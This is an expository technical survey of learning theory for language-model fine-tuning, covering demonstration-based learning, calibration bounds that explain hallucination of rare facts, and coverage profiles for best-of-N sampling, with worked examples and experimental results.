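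Hanneke and colleagues adapt the argument to repeated questions about a single prompt with three possible answers, where each candidate rule accepts a different pair. For example, suppose answers 1 and 2 are both correct two thirds of the time, and only 3 is correct the rest of the time, perhaps because different graders apply different standards. If the demonstrator picks evenly between 1 and 2 when both are correct, each answer appears in a third of the demonstrations. The demonstrations would look the same if the pair were 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The best fixed answer is right two thirds of the time, but a learner that cannot tell which pair it is can guarantee being right at most five ninths of the time.

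Joshi and colleagues also assume that the reward class is finite. Hanneke and colleagues show that for some infinite classes, no learner can succeed from demonstrations alone. In their example, all the rules but one accept the answer 1 on every prompt, together with either 2 or 3, depending on the prompt. The remaining rule accepts 2 and 3 on every prompt but never 1. If the demonstrator never answers 1, the learner cannot tell whether 1 is correct. If it answers 1, it may be wrong on every prompt, and if it chooses between 2 and 3 on a new prompt, it may be guessing. The full set of correct answers to one prompt would be enough to determine which kind of rule applies. Changing the loss function would not help, because the demonstrations do not contain this information.

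Their general result extends the reasoning about the twenty answers. A demonstrator can give only answers that several rules accept. The learner then can't tell those rules apart, so it must look for an answer that all of them accept. Even when this is possible, it can take many demonstrations. If there are finitely many possible answers and each prompt has at most ℓ correct ones, the number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of ε can grow as fast as 1/ε^ℓ. With three correct answers per prompt, halving the error rate could take eight times as many demonstrations. This growth rate applies to the hardest classes, and others of similar complexity need far fewer.

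In tasks with several steps, a learner can fail even when it knows the reward function exactly. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes a family of such tasks, in which the reward class has only one member. Success depends on choosing the right first action from a rarely visited starting state, and the reward function contains no information about where each action leads. Ordinary text generation does not have this problem because each new token is just added to the text. The case for modelling rewards instead of policies is weaker for an agent that operates a computer, which does have this problem.

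### Pretrained networks and their policy classes

The failure with the strict and lenient rules depends on how the learner breaks ties between policies with equal likelihood. Joshi and colleagues prove that some maximum-likelihood policy is nearly always wrong, but the policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood and is never wrong. If the learner chose its answer to each uncovered prompt by coin flip, it would be right about half the time.

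A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so raising the probability of 0 on a thousand prompts will very probably raise it on similar ones. It also starts from pretrained weights, which already favour some answers over others. Training therefore does not break ties in the worst possible way, and the theorem is a weak forecast of what a fine-tuned network will do. The theorem is more persuasive as an argument that, when a network does answer new prompts correctly, low loss on the demonstrations cannot be the whole explanation. The network's design, its pretraining and the training procedure must account for the rest.

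This objection does not apply to the example with twenty answers, which has no ties. That example is weak because its policies must choose evenly among all the answers some rule accepts. Developers do not train networks with this restriction, and a transformer can easily learn to give the same answer every time. If the transformer's policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, and training can reach only a small part of that class, then the guarantee for small policy classes applies and the example no longer gives a reason to expect failure.

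That may well be the case when the demonstrator is another language model of similar design. It is harder to believe when the demonstrations come from hundreds of people with different habits, and Joshi and colleagues say the assumption of a small policy class is often unrealistic. Maximum likelihood can also fail when the class isn't restricted to policies that choose evenly. In Rohatgi and colleagues' example, which had no such restriction, it chose a policy with a lower average loss over one that was nearly always right.

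A transformer of a given size has the same number of possible settings whether it writes answers or scores them, so parameter counts alone do not favour either approach. The policy class in the theoretical comparison was infinite because it allowed every conceivable way of choosing among correct answers, which a transformer of fixed size does not. In practice, the comparison depends on whether a transformer of that size can more closely match the demonstrator's behaviour or the rule that determines which answers are correct. For a proof or a program, recognising a correct answer seems easier than imitating the demonstrator, since a checker can ignore style. For an essay, it is less clear that a compact rule of correctness exists at all.

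In response to the practical success of maximum likelihood, Joshi and colleagues point out that fine-tuned models are often still unsatisfactory. They suggest that matching the demonstrator may be impossible with the policy classes and amounts of data that developers use. Their paper does not test this conjecture with experiments on language models. Unsatisfactory models could equally result from flawed demonstrations or from facts that cannot be determined from the training data.

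The paper leaves open how learning with a transformer policy class compares with learning with a transformer reward class, and whether the gap between the two assumptions persists for these classes. It acknowledges that pretraining gives developers a policy, not a reward class, but does not establish how much the knowledge in that policy contributes to later success or how one might build a reward class from it.

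## Why a calibrated model must get rare facts wrong

A question about someone's birthday has only one correct answer, so the difficulties that come with many correct answers do not arise. But no amount of data about other people's birthdays helps narrow down that answer.

A model that was never given the relevant date could answer "I don't know". The calibration account explains why, after training on log loss, it is likely to state a false date instead. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applies this idea to the facts that a language model states. The model is calibrated if each group of statements to which it gives roughly the same probability is, as a whole, as common in the data source as in the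 model's output.

Calibration does not require much skill. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every day is calibrated, and so is a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over facts rather than tokens, so the probabilities of all the ways to word a fact are added together. They point out that the old trigram models had well-calibrated token probabilities and still produced mostly gibberish. Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible wording, so calibration under their definition is impractical to measure for most real models.

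### Estimating how much the training data leave out

The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the source does not appear in the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, but the Good–Turing method estimates it as the singleton rate, the fraction of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose the training data are ten birthday notices: three for Ana, two each for Ben and Chloe, and one each for Dev, Ella and Farid. The last three are singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 3/10, or 30%.

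We can see why this works by setting aside each notice in turn and checking whether the other nine contain the same fact. They do for every notice about Ana, Ben or Chloe, but not for the three about Dev, Ella and Farid, so three of the ten notices contain a fact that the others don't. An eleventh notice should therefore have about a 30% chance of containing a new fact, or slightly less because it could match any of ten earlier notices rather than nine.

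The singleton rate is a share of notices, not of people. Three of the six people appear only once, but the rate is 30% because the other three account for 70% of the notices.

Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to a guarantee that Kalai and Vempala take from earlier work, the estimate from m independent examples differs from the missing mass by at most

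1/m + 2.42 √(log(4/δ)/m),

with probability at least 1 − δ, however common or rare the individual facts are. For ten notices this margin is more than 100%, so it means nothing. For a million examples and δ = 0.05, it is about half a percentage point.

A training set that covers much of the web may still contain many singletons. Kalai and Vempala give two reasons. Developers remove duplicates from training text, and in many collections a constant share of the entities appears exactly once however large the collection grows. The facts that come to mind tend to be well known, but most of the facts in the minutes of a public meeting may appear nowhere else.

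### The 2024 bound

Kalai and Vempala work in a deliberately favourable setting. Each training document states at most one fact, every stated fact is true, and the model writes without a prompt. A typical document is a post reporting that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They then make two assumptions about statements of this kind:

- True statements are sparse, meaning that plausible false ones vastly outnumber them. Most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened.
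- Unseen statements are regular. Given the training data, each one is equally likely to be true, and none has a higher expected frequency than another.

The second assumption does not hold for statements that follow a rule. A model can learn to tell that 17 is less than 124,398 even if nobody has written this down, so there is no statistical reason for it to make mistakes about such inequalities.

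With probability at least 99%, any model trained on m such documents then satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − cal − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√m.

The error rate here is the share of the model's statements that are false, and cal measures its miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1. If half of the lunch posts in the training data are singletons, a well-calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports.

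To see why the bound holds, suppose the missing mass is 30%. A model that only repeats its training data gives 100% of its probability to statements that make up 70% of what the source produces, so it is miscalibrated by 30 points. A calibrated model must give about 30% of its probability to statements it has not seen. Almost all of these are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so almost all of the 30% falls on false statements.

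*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, a recent paper that builds on the bound, emphasises its practical use.

The 2026 paper points out that developers can use simple counts from a well-calibrated model's training data to estimate how often it will hallucinate.

The bound is weak for facts with few alternatives. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the singleton rate is higher than that. Birthdays also violate the regularity assumption. Once the training data contain Ana's birthday, every other date for Ana is certainly false, while any date remains possible for someone the data do not mention. Kalai and Vempala allow for such differences by multiplying the third term by a factor r, which compares the most likely unseen statement with the average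 one.

Without the assumption about expected frequencies, the third term grows in proportion to m. Das and Srivastava note that this makes the bound vacuous for a large enough training set, and they find a different condition under which some errors must occur.

### Using a model to classify statements

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues derived a more general bound that does not require the unseen statements to be equally likely. They showed that a calibrated model can avoid false statements only if its probabilities separate valid statements from false ones.

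Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with |V| and |E| members. A test draws half of its items from the source, whose statements are all valid, and the other half uniformly at random from E. Any language model can be used to classify these items. An item counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as false otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of items classified incorrectly.

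Let T be the set of statements above the threshold. Write p̂(T) for the probability that the model produces a statement in T, and p(T) for the probability that the source does. In this bound, cal is the difference between the two, |p̂(T) − p(T)|. Every model then satisfies

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − cal.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately:

1. Some false statements may lie above the threshold. Each is one of |E| equally likely items in half of the test, so it adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate. But the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to the error rate.
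2. Some valid statements may lie below the threshold. If the source produces such statements 30% of the time, they add 15% to the misclassification rate. A calibrated model must also produce statements from below the threshold 30% of the time. The valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 30% falls on false statements. If the model is miscalibrated, this amount can be smaller by up to cal.

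Adding the two parts gives the bound.

Suppose a source mentions 100 people's birthdays equally often, and the training data contain 70 of them. There are 36,400 plausible false statements, so the threshold is 1/36,400. There are 101 valid statements, counting "I don't know", which this source never produces. Suppose a model gives each of the 70 known birthdays a probability of 1%, and spreads 1% evenly over the 365 dates for each of the other 30 people. Each guess then has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold. The model therefore classifies the 30 unseen birthdays as false, and its misclassification rate is 15%. It is calibrated at this threshold, so its error rate must be at least 30% minus 101/36,400, or 29.7%. Its actual error rate is 29.9%, because one guess in 365 is right.

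Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes on a lecture by Adam Kalai, check the bound on models that never make an error. A similar check for the 100 birthdays gives these results:

| Model | Misclassification rate | cal | Guaranteed error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the source exactly | 0% | 0% | none | 0% |
| Repeats 70 birthdays and guesses the others | 15% | 0% | 29.7% | 29.9% |
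| Only repeats the 70 birthdays | 15% | 30% | none | 0% |
| Always "I don't know" | 50% | 100% | none | 0% |
| All statements equally likely | 50% | 0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A model can thus avoid errors either by matching the source exactly, which requires the other 30 birthdays, or by being miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise responds "I don't know", so it never hallucinates.

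The bound applies whether the misclassification happens because the model is poorly suited to the task, such as counting letters, or because the answer is too hard to compute, or for any other reason. Suppose the source consists of encrypted messages, each with its correct decryption, and the model does not have the key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient method can tell a correct decryption from a random message. A calibrated model that runs efficiently must then give a wrong decryption almost every time, however many examples it has seen.

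### Why log loss leads to calibration

The argument depends on cal being small, and Kalai and colleagues use a simple adjustment to the model to show why we should expect this. They multiply the probability of every statement in T by 1 + α, where α is a small positive or negative number. They then divide all probabilities by 1 + α p̂(T), so that they again add up to 1.

The division raises the loss on every statement by log(1 + α p̂(T)). The multiplication lowers the loss on statements in T by log(1 + α), and the source produces such statements with probability p(T). The average loss therefore changes by

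log(1 + α p̂(T)) − p(T) log(1 + α).

For small α this is approximately α × (p̂(T) − p(T)). If the model gives T too much probability, a slightly negative α lowers the loss, and if it gives T too little, a slightly positive α does. Neither adjustment can help a model that is already at a minimum of the loss, so the two probabilities must be equal there and cal must be zero, provided that the network can make this adjustment.

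Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to statements above the threshold, but they make up only 70% of the source. Reducing their share to 70% lowers the average loss by 0.15 per statement. To do this, the network only has to become less confident overall, without learning any new facts, which seems easy for a large network.

This is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns a single threshold. Developers can estimate it by comparing how often real and generated statements exceed the threshold. OpenAI found that the pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and less so after reinforcement learning. This is indirect evidence that pretrained models are calibrated, but Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over the statements a model generates.

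A model can have a low loss and still rarely make false statements. Kalai and Vempala show this with a model that outputs a fixed, harmless word 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It makes false statements less than 1% of the time, yet its loss per document is at most log 100, or about 4.6, higher than the ordinary model's. For a document of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 2 each, that adds only about 0.2% to the total loss. But the model is badly miscalibrated, and further training would soon remove this behavior. The calibration account therefore depends on training that comes close to a minimum of the loss, not just on a model that predicts text well.

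The argument also uses the average loss over new statements from the source, whereas training lowers the loss on the training examples. Those examples contain only the 70 known birthdays, so a model that minimised the training loss alone would only repeat them and never make an error. Pretraining mostly uses each text once or a few times, so its training loss stays close to the loss on new text. The rescaling argument is therefore more convincing for pretraining than for a model trained for many passes over a small set of examples.

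### Prompts and demonstrations

The same bound holds when the model responds to prompts. The source now consists of prompts with correct responses, and the false half of the test pairs prompts from the same source with random wrong responses. For a prompt c, let V_c be the set of valid responses and E_c the set of plausible wrong ones. The threshold is 1 divided by the smallest |E_c|, and the bound becomes

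error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (largest |V_c|)/(smallest |E_c|) − cal.

The rescaling argument also carries over to fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues liken the training examples to ideal dialogues, such as those developers use to train one model on another's answers. Each example pairs a prompt with a correct response, as a fine-tuning demonstration does. The bound was intended for pretraining, but the inequality holds for any policy and any source of correct demonstrations.

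However, fine-tuning breaks several of the conditions that make the bound informative. Users' prompts differ from those in the demonstrations, and the researchers call it unrealistic to assume otherwise and expect the difference to cause more errors. For example, the question of whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead may be rare in training data, and a model may answer the more familiar question of whether feathers are heavier than lead.

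Fine-tuned models may also be poorly calibrated. Developers often train on the same few thousand demonstrations several times, which can lower the training loss while raising the loss on new demonstrations. Many then apply reinforcement learning, which does not minimise log loss. If cal is large, the bound allows a low error rate but does not guarantee one, since a miscalibrated model can also make many errors.

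The ratio of valid to wrong responses is a further difficulty because it divides the largest number of valid responses for any prompt by the smallest number of wrong responses for any prompt. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so including even one such question makes the ratio at least 1 and the bound uninformative for the entire collection. A single request with a vast number of correct answers, such as a proof, can have the same effect. Applying the bound to each type of question separately can avoid this, but the bound may still give little information about the tasks with many correct answers that concern Joshi and colleagues.

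For multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without the calibration term. With C options per question, there is always some threshold at which

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × misclassification rate.

If the model's probabilities do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the misclassification rate is one half, and the error rate with four options is at least 75%, the same as for random guessing. This result does not depend on calibration because the model must always pick an answer.

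### A singleton rate of 20%

Kalai and colleagues define arbitrary facts to obtain a figure for birthdays. Each prompt has one correct answer, drawn evenly at random from the possible answers and independently of other prompts. The source gives this answer with some fixed probability and otherwise gives "I don't know". The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose prompt appears with an answer exactly once.

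The training data contain no information about the answer to an unseen prompt, so we can treat the answer as drawn at random after training. Suppose the trained model gives k of the 365 dates a probability above the threshold. The chance that the true date is not among them is 1 − k/365, and the chance that a random wrong date is among them is k/365. These add up to 1 for any k, so the classifier does no better than a coin flip on unseen prompts. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at least roughly the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

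With m training examples and a probability of at least 99%, the result is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest |E_c|) − (35 + 6 log m)/√m − cal.

The 2 in the second term is the number of valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". For birthdays, this term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, compared with 82 percentage points for the corresponding term in the 2024 bound.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound cannot be much higher. They construct a perfectly calibrated model that, again with a probability of at least 99%, satisfies

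error rate ≤ singleton rate − (singleton rate)/(largest |E_c| + 1) + 13/√m.

This model memorises every answer in the training data. On unseen prompts it abstains as often as the source does, and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. For a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the two bounds are:

| Training examples | Every model errs at least | Some calibrated model errs at most |
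|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no guarantee | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The paper's main text suggests that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This is a fair approximation only for very large samples, and even then it is slightly too high, since a model that guesses evenly among the days of the year is right once in 365 times. The summary could also mislead readers about what to count. The theorem uses the share of examples that are singletons, which can be much smaller than the share of facts that appear once, as with Ana and the other five people.

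The figure for a million examples is low mainly because the proof rounds several intermediate steps upwards to get a simple formula, rather than because of how models behave. Without this rounding, the same argument guarantees an error rate of about 17% at a million examples. It still guarantees nothing at 10,000, a realistic number of demonstrations for fine-tuning.

The theorem also assumes that the model learns only from the examples used to compute the singleton rate. A fine-tuned model starts from pretrained weights, so it may correctly answer a question that no demonstration covers if the answer appeared many times in pretraining. To apply the theorem to such a model, one would have to count mentions in all of its training text, not only in the demonstrations.

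The predicted error rate depends on the kind of fact. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is practically zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Many dates of birth and death appear in only one obituary, so models should often get those wrong. Authors and publishers list books and articles in many places, so few references should be singletons, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that here the network is a poor model, less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but the missing mass does not explain these errors.

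No learner can expect to get an unseen birthday right more than 1 time in 365, whatever its training objective, so maximum likelihood does not cause the missing knowledge. But when the source always answers, training on log loss does favour guessing over saying "I don't know". Suppose a calibrated model that guesses evenly on unseen prompts switched to answering "I don't know" to them. With a missing mass of 20%, it would lose only about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy and would make no errors. However, it would be miscalibrated by 20 points, and its log loss would be infinite because it would give the correct answers to those prompts zero probability.

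## How a model can give correct answers too little probability

Average log loss can be high because a model gives slightly too little probability to many answers or far too little to a few. This difference matters when people sample several answers and check them, because repeated sampling will find an answer that the model gives 1% of the time but not one that it never gives. Chen and colleagues therefore base their account of coverage on how often a model gives a demonstrated answer far less probability than the demonstrator does.

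Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the model and returns the one with the highest reward. For example, a programmer might run tests on a hundred candidate programs and keep one that passes. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the correct answers to a prompt have total probability p under the model, pass@k on that prompt is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, a single answer is wrong 99% of the time, but 300 samples include a correct one about 95% of the time.

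Whether the output is correct also depends on how the program picks an answer. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.3 and seven correct answers 0.1 each. Its most probable answer is wrong, a single sampled answer is right 70% of the time, and the best of five samples is right 99.8% of the time. If instead the first answer were correct and the other seven wrong, the most probable answer would be right, but a single sample would be right only 30% of the time.

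### The coverage profile

For a demonstrator π̃ and a trained model π̂, the coverage profile is

Cov_N = Pr[π̃(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N],

with x drawn from the prompts and y from the demonstrator's answers. It is the share of the demonstrator's answers to which the model gives at least N times too little probability, so a smaller value means better coverage. Suppose the demonstrator answers the prime-number prompt with 2, 3 and 5, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives these answers 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01. Only the answer 5 is badly underweighted, by a factor of 10. Cov_N is therefore 10% for N from 2 to 10, and zero for any larger N.

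A small Cov_N guarantees that best-of-N sampling works. Suppose the demonstrator is always correct, and at least half of its probability on a prompt goes to answers that the model underweights by less than a factor of N. The model then gives those answers a total probability of at least 1/(2N), so the chance that 2N log(1/ε) samples all miss them is at most ε. Chen and colleagues show more generally that if Cov_N is at most one half, this many samples bring the expected reward to within Cov_N + ε of the demonstrator's. For example, if Cov_100 is 5% and ε is 1%, 921 samples are enough to come within 6 percentage points.

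They also prove that, conversely, for any model and any number of samples k ≥ 2, some right-or-wrong reward makes the best of k samples fall short of the demonstrator by at least half of Cov_2k. That reward accepts only the answers that the model underweights by a factor of 2k or more. Real grading rules usually put the model at less of a disadvantage. In Joshi and colleagues' trivial case, where every answer is correct, a model can have very poor coverage and perfect accuracy, so poor coverage is a warning sign of wrong answers but doesn't prove that they will occur.

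Good coverage still requires a model to resemble the demonstrator, but much less closely than cloning does. If a prompt has two possible answers, a model that gives each a probability of one half gives every answer at least half the probability that any demonstrator would, even if it has learned nothing about which answer the demonstrator prefers. Spreading probability evenly stops working when there are a million possible answers, because each gets a probability of only one in a million.

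### Why average loss is a poor guide to coverage

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π̃(y | x)/π̂(y | x)) over the demonstrator's answers. It equals the model's average log loss minus the demonstrator's own, so training that lowers one lowers the other. The coverage profile uses the same log ratio but measures how often it reaches log N, not its average. The two are related by the bound

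Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N).

If the KL divergence is 1, the bound guarantees that the model underweights at most 17% of the demonstrator's answers by a factor of N = 1,000 or more. To lower that maximum to 5%, N would have to be about 1.3 billion. The bound is nearly tight in some cases, such as when the demonstrator gives a rare answer with probability p and the model gives it with probability p/N.

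The problem is worse for long answers, because the KL divergence of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens. Chen and colleagues construct a family of models with a single adjustable parameter. For any method of selecting a model from this family, there is a demonstrator in the family for which the KL divergence is at least n/(4m) with probability at least one quarter, where n is the number of tokens and m is the number of demonstrations. Combined with the bound above, this suggests that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the answer. But best-of-N sampling often works for long answers, so this argument is incomplete.

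The squared Hellinger distance gives a better bound because it is at most 2, so a few severely underweighted answers cannot dominate it. Each answer that the model underweights by a factor of N contributes at least (1 − 1/√N)² times its probability under the demonstrator. With a million policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the earlier guarantee put the squared distance at 1.05% or less, so Cov_100 is at most 1.3%. But this bound never falls below 1.05%, however large N becomes, so it shows little benefit from tolerating a larger factor.

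The KL divergence can be infinite even when coverage is good. Suppose the demonstrator answers "heads" 1% of the time and "tails" otherwise, and the learner sets its probability of heads to the observed frequency. With 100 demonstrations, the learner has a 37% chance of seeing no heads. It then gives heads a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but Cov_N is only 1% for every N above about 1. With 10,000 demonstrations, the observed frequency will almost certainly be above 0.5%, so the learner underweights heads by less than a factor of 2.

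The average KL divergence over possible samples is infinite in both cases, since a sample without heads is always possible. Coverage doesn't have this problem because an answer that is likely to be missing from m demonstrations can't account for much more than 1/m of the demonstrator's answers. This is the same missing mass that leads a calibrated model to invent facts. Here it can worsen coverage by at most the share of answers that are missing, however badly the model underweights them.

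### Why maximum likelihood improves coverage

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues extends this result from coins to general policy classes. It assumes that the class Π contains the demonstrator. For a finite class and N ≥ 8, the MLE satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Cov_N ≤ C × [ log|Π| / (m log N) + (log K_N + log(1/δ)) / m ],

where C is a constant. K_N is the number of policies needed to represent the class roughly, so that every policy in Π agrees with one of them on the probability of every answer to within a small power of N. A larger N permits a rougher representation, so K_N shrinks. For infinite classes, the theorem replaces |Π| with a similar count at a finer resolution.

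The proof compares the likelihood of a policy with that of the demonstrator:

1. If a policy badly underweights a certain share of the demonstrator's answers, then roughly that share of the demonstrations will show it. Checking this only requires counting, so a rough representation of the class is enough.
2. Each such demonstration lowers the policy's log-likelihood, relative to the demonstrator's, by about log N or more.
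3. The policy can make up some of this on the other demonstrations by fitting chance patterns in the sample, but only by an amount of order log|Π| in total.
4. The MLE has at least as high a likelihood as the demonstrator, so its losses cannot exceed its gains. The number of badly underweighted demonstrations is therefore at most of order log|Π|/log N, apart from the counting error in step 1.

Coverage improves with fewer demonstrations than log loss does because the argument doesn't depend on how far losses exceed log N. A bound on the KL divergence must count their full size, which can grow with the length of the answer or be infinite. Raising N also helps, but slowly. Increasing it from 8 to 4,096 cuts the first term to a quarter of its value.

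Both terms are necessary for some classes if the learner uses maximum likelihood. For convex classes, which also contain mixtures of good policies, the first term instead falls as a power of N. In linear models with many parameters, the bound depends on how many tokens are hard to predict from the preceding text, rather than directly on the total number of tokens. In many answers, a few tokens determine the course of the answer and most others are nearly certain, so this effective length may be much shorter than the actual length.

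### Coverage when the class lacks the demonstrator

The theorem changes how to interpret Rohatgi and colleagues' example, in which policy B had lower log loss than policy A despite being wrong on 14% of prompts rather than 0.1%. With five samples and a reliable checker, policy B's error rate falls to about 0.02%, because its only fault is an occasional wrong first token. Policy A's error rate stays at 0.1% for any realistic number of samples, because it writes whole answers by coin flip on rare prompts. The policy with lower log loss is therefore worse for someone who samples once but better for someone who can sample five times and check the answers.

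But minimising log loss can also select the policy with worse coverage. The following example uses the same idea as a construction by Chen and colleagues. Every prompt has two answers, which the demonstrator gives equally often, and rare prompts make up 1% of the total. The first policy gives the two answers probabilities of 18% and 82% on common prompts and matches the demonstrator on rare ones. The second matches the demonstrator on common prompts but gives one answer to each rare prompt a probability of only 1 in 2,000. The average KL divergence is 0.26 for the first policy and 0.03 for the second, so maximum likelihood will favour the second. Yet the second policy underweights 0.5% of the demonstrator's answers by a factor of 1,000, while the first never underweights an answer by more than a factor of 3.

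Joshi and colleagues prove a positive result for a class that may lack the demonstrator. It concerns policies that choose evenly among all the answers some rule accepts, and assumes that one of the rules is the true one and the demonstrator is always correct. Let κ be the largest number of answers that any rule accepts for a prompt. Given at least

(log|R| + log(1/δ)) / ε

demonstrations, the MLE gives some correct answer a probability of at least 1/κ on all but a fraction ε of prompts, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million rules, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this takes about 1,700 demonstrations.

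The selected rule must accept every demonstrated answer, because otherwise its policy would give the data zero probability. As with questions that have one correct answer, enough demonstrations will very probably eliminate every rule that rejects all the correct answers on more than a fraction ε of prompts. The selected rule therefore accepts at least one correct answer on nearly every prompt, and its policy gives that answer the same probability as every other answer the rule accepts.

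In the earlier example with twenty answers, that share was one in ten, so a user who can recognise a correct answer has a 95% chance of finding one within 29 samples. If κ is 1,000, the guarantee allows a probability as low as 0.1%, and the same confidence may take about 3,000 samples. An essay with twenty places where either of two words would do already has about a million correct versions. Joshi and colleagues consider the guarantee unhelpful in general because κ grows exponentially with the length of such answers, and a user who samples only once may get a wrong answer with a probability of up to 1 − 1/κ.

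### Experiments on paths through graphs

Chen and colleagues tested whether training can lower log loss while making coverage worse. They trained a small transformer to find a path from a start to a target through eight intermediate layers of four nodes each. Two layers had two usable nodes each, the other six had one each, and the remaining nodes were dead ends. Each graph therefore had four valid paths, and the demonstrator used one of them.

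At both forks, the demonstrator followed a rule based on whether the node and layer numbers were odd or even. It followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The graph determined which rule applied, but working this out required a calculation over half of its nodes, which was too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained the model on 512,000 prompts from a broader mixture of graphs and then fine-tuned it for 50,000 steps.

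The KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, but coverage improved only at first. It was best when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well, then deteriorated as the model favoured the common rule over the other. Every fine-tuning batch contained new examples, so memorising repeated demonstrations does not explain the decline.

A simplified calculation shows how the measures come apart. Suppose a model cannot tell the two kinds of graph apart and divides all its probability between the path for the common rule and the path for the rare rule:

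| Common path, rare path | Average log loss | Most probable answer correct | One sample correct | Best of 4 correct | Best of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 0.55 | 90% | 58% | 96.4% | over 99.9% |
| 90%, 10% | 0.33 | 90% | 82% | 93.4% | 98.1% |
| 98%, 2% | 0.41 | 90% | 88% | 90.8% | 92.8% |

The model in the middle row has the lowest log loss because its probabilities match how often each rule applies. It is also more accurate than the top-row model on a single sample, but does worse on the best of 16. The bottom-row model is more confident still, and improves on the middle one only in single-sample accuracy. A user who always takes the most probable answer would notice no difference between the three models.

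A separate experiment varied the path length, using 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers and 16 random seeds. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. Another 5% had forks in half of their layers and a rule too hard to learn from the available data. In the remaining 1%, the demonstrator chose at random among 16 valid paths. At the end of training, the KL divergence was higher for longer paths, in proportion to their length, while coverage did not depend on length. A model that guesses at every fork in the hard graphs underweights the correct path by a factor of 16 with 8 layers and 4,096 with 24. The KL divergence reflects that increase, but at thresholds of 16 or below, the coverage profile counts the same 5% of graphs at every path length.

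The researchers designed both tasks to produce these effects, so the results confirm the mechanism but don't show how common it is in language models. In the task with two rules, KL divergence and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well when N was small, but coverage predicted it better when N was large.

### Coverage in fine-tuned language models

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found the same conflict in a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems, training it to give the answer directly without any reasoning, and tested it on 500 others:

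| Passes over the training data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

As training went on, single answers became more accurate, but large batches of answers became less likely to contain a correct one. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence. The model gave more and more probability to the answer it reached by always choosing the most probable next token. Many of these confident answers were wrong, and when they were, drawing more samples mostly repeated the same mistake.

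This conflict arises only with more than one problem, because raising the probability of a correct answer to a single problem always raises pass@k. Chen, Raventós and colleagues illustrate it with two problems. A model that is certain of the right answer to one and of a wrong answer to the other scores 50% however many samples it draws. A model that gives each right answer a probability of 10% scores 10% with one sample, but overtakes the confident model at seven samples. Easy training problems seem to make overconfidence worse. Late in the first pass, further training on the easiest problems was already reducing performance at 256 samples.

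Answering without reasoning exaggerates the effect. When the model learned from worked solutions, pass@1 rose from 4.3% after one epoch to 9.9% after five. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% after three epochs and then fell to 60.9%, a change within the margin of error. Pass@4K also overstates the ability of a model that guesses widely, because thousands of guesses at a short numerical answer will sometimes include the right one. The direct-answer results are therefore good evidence of growing overconfidence, but weaker evidence that the model lost problem-solving ability.

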